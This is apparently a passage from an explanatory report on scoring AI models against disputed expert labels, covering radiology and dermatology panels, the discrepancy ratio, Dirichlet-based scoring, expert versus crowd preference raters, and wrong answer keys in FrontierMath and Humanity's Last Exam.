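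That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, at least two answers would have had a majority on about 80 percent of prompts. The result shows that people often accept more than one answer, but not that they agree on which ones. The participants' written reasons are better evidence because they show that some discarded answers had coherent support, including one that weighed solidarity with Gaza against a worker's obligations to an employer.

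Chua and colleagues did not train a model, and the loss they describe depends on how a developer uses the verdicts. If two answers receive equal scores, the formula for the trained model leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so the model can still give either one. But if the developer records one of them as the winner, the model learns to stop giving the other. Two or more answers tied for first place on 41 percent of the prompts, so an arbitrary tie-break would have decided which one the model learned to give.

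None of these experiments trained a language model on real disagreements between specialists. Ali and colleagues used lay raters, the noise studies used simulated label flips, and Ye and colleagues used physicians only for testing. A direct test would have several physicians judge the same answers, train one model on all their judgments and another on the majority's, and ask physicians from outside the panel to compare the two models.

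## How can a model be scored when the experts disagree?

When experts disagree, a model's score depends on who sat on the panel as well as on how good the model is. Even a model that always gives the profession's majority view will lose points, because a small panel sometimes votes the other way. Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with this, and each defines "as good as an expert" differently.

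### The limit on measured accuracy

Suppose 60 percent of all radiologists would call a certain kind of nodule suspicious. A developer asks five radiologists, chosen at random, to read each test scan and records the majority verdict. The majority will call the nodule suspicious only 68 percent of the time. A model that always labels these nodules suspicious will therefore average 68 percent on these scans, and no model that sees only the scan can average higher.

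A radiologist from outside the panel does even worse, because she has a 40 percent chance of holding the minority view. She matches the panel with probability 0.6 × 0.683 + 0.4 × 0.317, or 54 percent.

| Experts who favour the verdict | Model that always gives it, scored against a panel of five | Another expert, scored against the same panel |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 54% |
| 70% | 84% | 63% |
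| 80% | 94% | 77% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% |

On the most contested scans, the model scores 14 points higher than a typical radiologist. This advantage comes from its consistency rather than from any information that radiologists lack.

Disagreement also makes models harder to tell apart. If one model gives the profession's majority view on 90 percent of the 60/40 scans and another on 70 percent, they score 65 and 57 percent. By the earlier formula for flipped labels, detecting the difference takes about 7.5 times as many scans as it would with labels that always matched the majority view. A larger panel helps, since the vote of 101 radiologists would match that view 98 percent of the time, but few developers could pay for one.

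When a model is scored against one expert's verdict per case, the disagreement rate gives a range for the best possible score. If a share m of experts hold the minority view, two experts differ with probability 2m(1 − m), and the best possible model is wrong with probability m. Since 1 − m is between one half and 1, that model's error rate is between half the disagreement rate and all of it. On HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases, so the best possible score against a single physician is between 77.5 and 89 percent.

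These limits apply only when expert judgments are the reference standard. If the standard is a biopsy result, a model could in principle score 100 percent on nodules the radiologists disagree about.

### Separating agreed and contested cases

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, develop this argument for medical datasets. They assume that another expert's chance of matching the majority label equals the share of the panel that chose it. If three of five doctors chose the label, another doctor's expected score is 60 percent. On 100 such cases, that doctor has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 percent or more. If nine in ten doctors agree on each case, the chance rises to 99 percent.

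They tested the assumption on the CheXpert test set of 500 chest X-rays. Each label was the majority vote of five radiologists. Three other radiologists matched the label 63 percent of the time when the vote was 3–2 and 95 percent of the time when it was unanimous, close to what the assumption predicts. The next table compares these three radiologists' average accuracy with that of Google's Gemini 3. In the table, "support devices" are objects such as tubes and pacemakers.

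| Finding | 3–2 vote: model / radiologists | 4–1 vote | Unanimous | All X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 63% / 66% | 72% / 79% | 91% / 98% | 75% / 81% |
| Whitish areas in the lung | 59% / 62% | 82% / 83% | 89% / 96% | 81% / 86% |
| Support devices | 62% / 67% | 77% / 90% | 72% / 98% | 72% / 93% |

The model trailed the radiologists by five points on support devices when the panel was split and by 26 when it was unanimous. The contested X-rays thus hid a serious weakness. Elangovan and colleagues suspect that contested cases similarly hid weaknesses in models earlier said to have reached expert level on CheXpert, where one model had an F1 score of 0.60 and the radiologists 0.62. Contested cases can also mislead a developer choosing between models. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on the 3–2 votes but worse on the unanimous ones.

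Some of the other evidence is weaker. For enlarged hearts, the overall F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.66 for Gemini 3 and 0.68 for the radiologists, but on unanimous X-rays they were 0.35 and 0.70. Only 3.7 percent of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so the large F1 gap depends on about six positive cases. The accuracy gap on unanimous X-rays was seven points, the same as on X-rays with 4–1 votes.

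Elangovan and colleagues also analysed about 200,000 mammograms, for which they had no doctor from outside the panel. They simulated one by randomly picking one of the verdicts that had produced each label. This simulated doctor necessarily scored 100 percent on unanimous cases, which exaggerates the model's disadvantage there.

Under this approach, a model is as good as an expert if it matches the panel as often as an outside expert does, particularly on cases where the panel agrees. But those cases tend to be easy, and patients with ambiguous scans need a diagnosis too. A developer should report results for both agreed and disputed cases, along with the number of cases, the share of positives and the number of verdicts per case, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend. The share of positives matters because F1, like kappa, is lower when a finding is rare, even if experts mostly agree.

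The developer should group cases by the experts' votes, not by the models' mistakes. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examines photographs of skin lesions that both neural networks and dermatologists consistently misclassified. Agreement among dermatologists, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.275 on these images and 0.456 on control images. Images that models misclassify are thus often hard for people too, but a test set chosen for models' failures can't give a fair estimate of how well models do on contested cases in general.

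### Comparing the model with one more expert

Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, compare a model's disagreement with the experts to the experts' disagreement with each other. In its simplest form, the idea is

ratio = average disagreement between model and expert / average disagreement between two experts

A ratio of 1 means that the model differs from the experts as much as they differ from one another, so replacing an expert with the model would not change the overall level of disagreement. A ratio below 1 means that the model is closer to the experts than they are to each other. On the 60/40 nodules, a model that always gives the majority view disagrees with a random radiologist 40 percent of the time, while two radiologists disagree with each other 48 percent of the time, so the ratio is 0.83.

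For yes-or-no verdicts, one can calculate the measure from summary statistics, without the individual labels. Lovchinsky and colleagues applied it to two medical imaging tasks and report that their models outperformed the best human experts in the data.

"Best" here means closest to the other experts. The measure assumes that the experts don't all make the same errors. If only one radiologist recognized the flat cancers that her colleagues mistake for scars, she would get a poor ratio, and a model that repeated their mistake would get a good one.

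When a model is compared with an individual expert, that expert's verdict also has to be kept out of the answer key. Otherwise the expert is scored partly against her own verdict, which gives her a large advantage over the model. If three people flip coins, each coin will match the majority of the three 75 percent of the time, but a fourth coin will match it only 50 percent of the time. A *leave-one-out* comparison removes this advantage by setting one expert aside, scoring both her and the model against the remaining experts, and repeating this for each expert.

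*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this design on photographs that patients took of their own skin. The public data contained 716 cases with verdicts from three dermatologists, and in 318 of them all three considered the photographs clear enough to judge. Because of how the public file stored the diagnoses, the researchers had to reconstruct which ones belonged together, and they succeeded in only 78 of the 318 cases. The dermatologists were less confident about these 78 cases and proposed more diagnoses for them than for the 240 excluded ones. A model that matched a dermatologist on the 78 cases might therefore do worse than the dermatologist on easier photographs.

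Small panels can also fail to produce a majority. For *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six skin pathologists read 73 cases to distinguish a type of skin cancer from a common wart. They were unanimous on 43 cases and split three against three on five. In four cases, most of them favoured a wart although the original label was cancer, so a model that agreed with the majority would have lost points there.

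### Scoring against several possible answers

Doctors often list several possible conditions in order of likelihood, called a *differential diagnosis*. In *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) object that test sets usually reduce such lists to one label. In one of their cases, six dermatologists looked at photographs of a skin lesion. The usual method gives a condition a weight of 1 if a dermatologist ranks it first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third, splits the weight equally in a tie, and then adds up each condition's weights. The next table shows this calculation for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and haemangioma, a growth of blood vessels.

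| Dermatologist | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| A | second, 0.50 | third, 0.33 |
| B | not listed | not listed |
| C | first, 1.00 | three-way tie for second, 0.17 |
| D | three-way tie for first, 0.33 | three-way tie for first, 0.33 |
| E | not listed | first, 1.00 |
| F | first, 1.00 | second, 0.50 |
| Total | 2.83 | 2.33 |
| Share of the weight for all conditions | 33% | 27% |

The label is therefore "haemangioma", although five dermatologists listed melanoma and only four listed haemangioma. An ordinary accuracy score would count a prediction of melanoma as wrong.

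Stutz and colleagues treat the shares in the last row as uncertain estimates and draw 1,000 sets of shares around them from a Dirichlet distribution. In each draw, the condition with the largest share counts as the right answer. A model's score is its average over the draws. In this example, one model suggested three conditions but left out either melanoma or haemangioma, and its list contained the right answer in 70 percent of the draws. Another model listed both and was right in every draw.

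The user has to choose a *reliability* γ, which expresses how far to trust the dermatologists and works roughly like the number of them. If a condition's estimated share is s, its share varies between draws with a standard deviation of

√(s(1 − s) / (γ + 1))

For haemangioma, this is about 18 percentage points when γ is 6 and 5 points when γ is 100. When γ is infinite, every draw gives the same answer, which is equivalent to ordinary scoring.

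The researchers also tried the Plackett-Luce model, which describes how a dermatologist might write the list. The dermatologist picks the first condition with a probability equal to its share, then picks the next from those that remain, and so on. The researchers prefer this version because dividing the weight in a tie is arbitrary. Both versions assume that the dermatologists judge independently, and neither uses the image.

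In a dataset with 419 possible conditions, at least a quarter of the cases had no clear top condition at medium reliability. A model's accuracy differed by up to four percentage points depending on the draw. Sorting the conditions into low, medium and high risk did not remove the problem. Developers often want to know how accurate a model is on high-risk cases, but for many lesions the verdicts left it unclear whether the case was high-risk.

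Stutz and colleagues conclude that ordinary scoring typically overestimates performance. The size of the overestimate depends on γ, because less trust in the dermatologists spreads the possible answers more widely. They recommend reporting results for a range of γ values, and they point out that ordinary scoring also makes an assumption about trust, since it trusts the aggregated label completely. To say that a model is as good as an expert by this measure, a researcher would have to leave out one dermatologist, draw possible answers from the others' lists, and find that the model and the omitted dermatologist have the same average score.

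The number of verdicts a test needs also depends on what it should measure. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that about 1,000 verdicts in total can give highly reproducible results if researchers divide them well between cases and raters. According to a summary by the news site DIGIT, more cases may help most when the score measures agreement with the majority, while capturing the full range of opinion takes more raters per case.

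### Does it matter who the raters are?

In a single-author preprint, Jha tested whether model rankings change when the verdicts come from experts instead of crowd workers. The main analysis uses the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent.

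This alone doesn't show that experts and crowd workers have different standards. Suppose every rater in both groups has an 80 percent chance of preferring the same answer. Two experts will sometimes both prefer the other answer by chance. Among comparisons where each group agrees internally, the groups would choose opposite winners 11 percent of the time. Measuring the effect of expertise would require a second pair of experts for each comparison, to show how often one pair of experts contradicts another.

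The six models in MultiPref ranked in the same order whichever group supplied the verdicts. Jha warns that this was partly luck. Switching groups typically changed the gap between two models' win rates by 2.6 percentage points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38 percent chance of swapping ranks. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range, neighbouring models would be 2.2 points apart. Each of the nine neighbouring pairs would have about a 19.5 percent chance of swapping, and the chance of at least one swap would be about 86 percent (1 − 0.805⁹).

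This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from six models. Jha supports it by noting that the same calculation gives a 28 percent chance of a change among six evenly spaced models, which matches the result from resampling the real data. But the match is weaker support than it seems, because the real models were not evenly spaced, and by the same calculation the closest pair alone had a 38 percent chance of swapping. A swap between two nearly equal models also matters little to someone choosing between them.

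Three language models acting as judges matched the crowd workers' majority more often than the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A judge's reported rate of agreement with humans therefore depends on which humans the developer hired. The judges may share the crowd workers' tastes, or the crowd workers' verdicts may have been less random and so easier to match. Answer order and output format mattered more than the choice of humans. Showing the two answers in the opposite order reversed the judges' preference on 24 to 45 percent of pairs. When Jha changed only the required output format, one judge gave the same verdict on 47 percent of pairs.

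### Wrong answers in tests written by experts

Even when a test question has a single right answer, the experts who wrote it can get that answer wrong. This happened with FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems written and checked by mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). After human review, Epoch released a corrected version in June that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). A breakdown on systems-analysis.ru lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed out of 350.

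If a third of the recorded answers are wrong, a mathematician who solves every problem scores only 67 percent. A model that can solve 90 percent of the problems scores about 60 percent, and one that can solve 60 percent scores about 40 percent, so the better model still ranks first. This fits Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

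*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a test of 2,500 questions written by specialists in dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, had one of its agents and independent experts check 321 chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent, while the other 20 percent depended on interpretation. Scale AI, which helped create the test, later did its own checks and estimated the error rate at 18 percent.

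The organizers' selection method probably increased the share of errors. They rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, but a model that gives the right answer appears to fail if the answer key is wrong. Suppose 5 percent of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80 percent of the rest. Of 1,000 questions, 190 with correct keys and up to 50 with wrong keys would pass this filter, so up to about 21 percent of the final test would have wrong keys. Careful review could have removed many of these, but reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

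These errors differ from real disagreement because evidence can settle them. Once it has, the test's owner should correct the key. Giving partial credit for the old answer would reward models for being wrong. For the 20 percent of chemistry and biology questions that depend on interpretation, the owner could instead add the missing assumption to the question, accept more than one answer, or leave the question out.

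Like the automatic filters for training labels, a review that checks only the questions where the models' answers differ from the experts' will miss errors that both make. Checking a random sample of the other questions would give some idea of how many errors remain.
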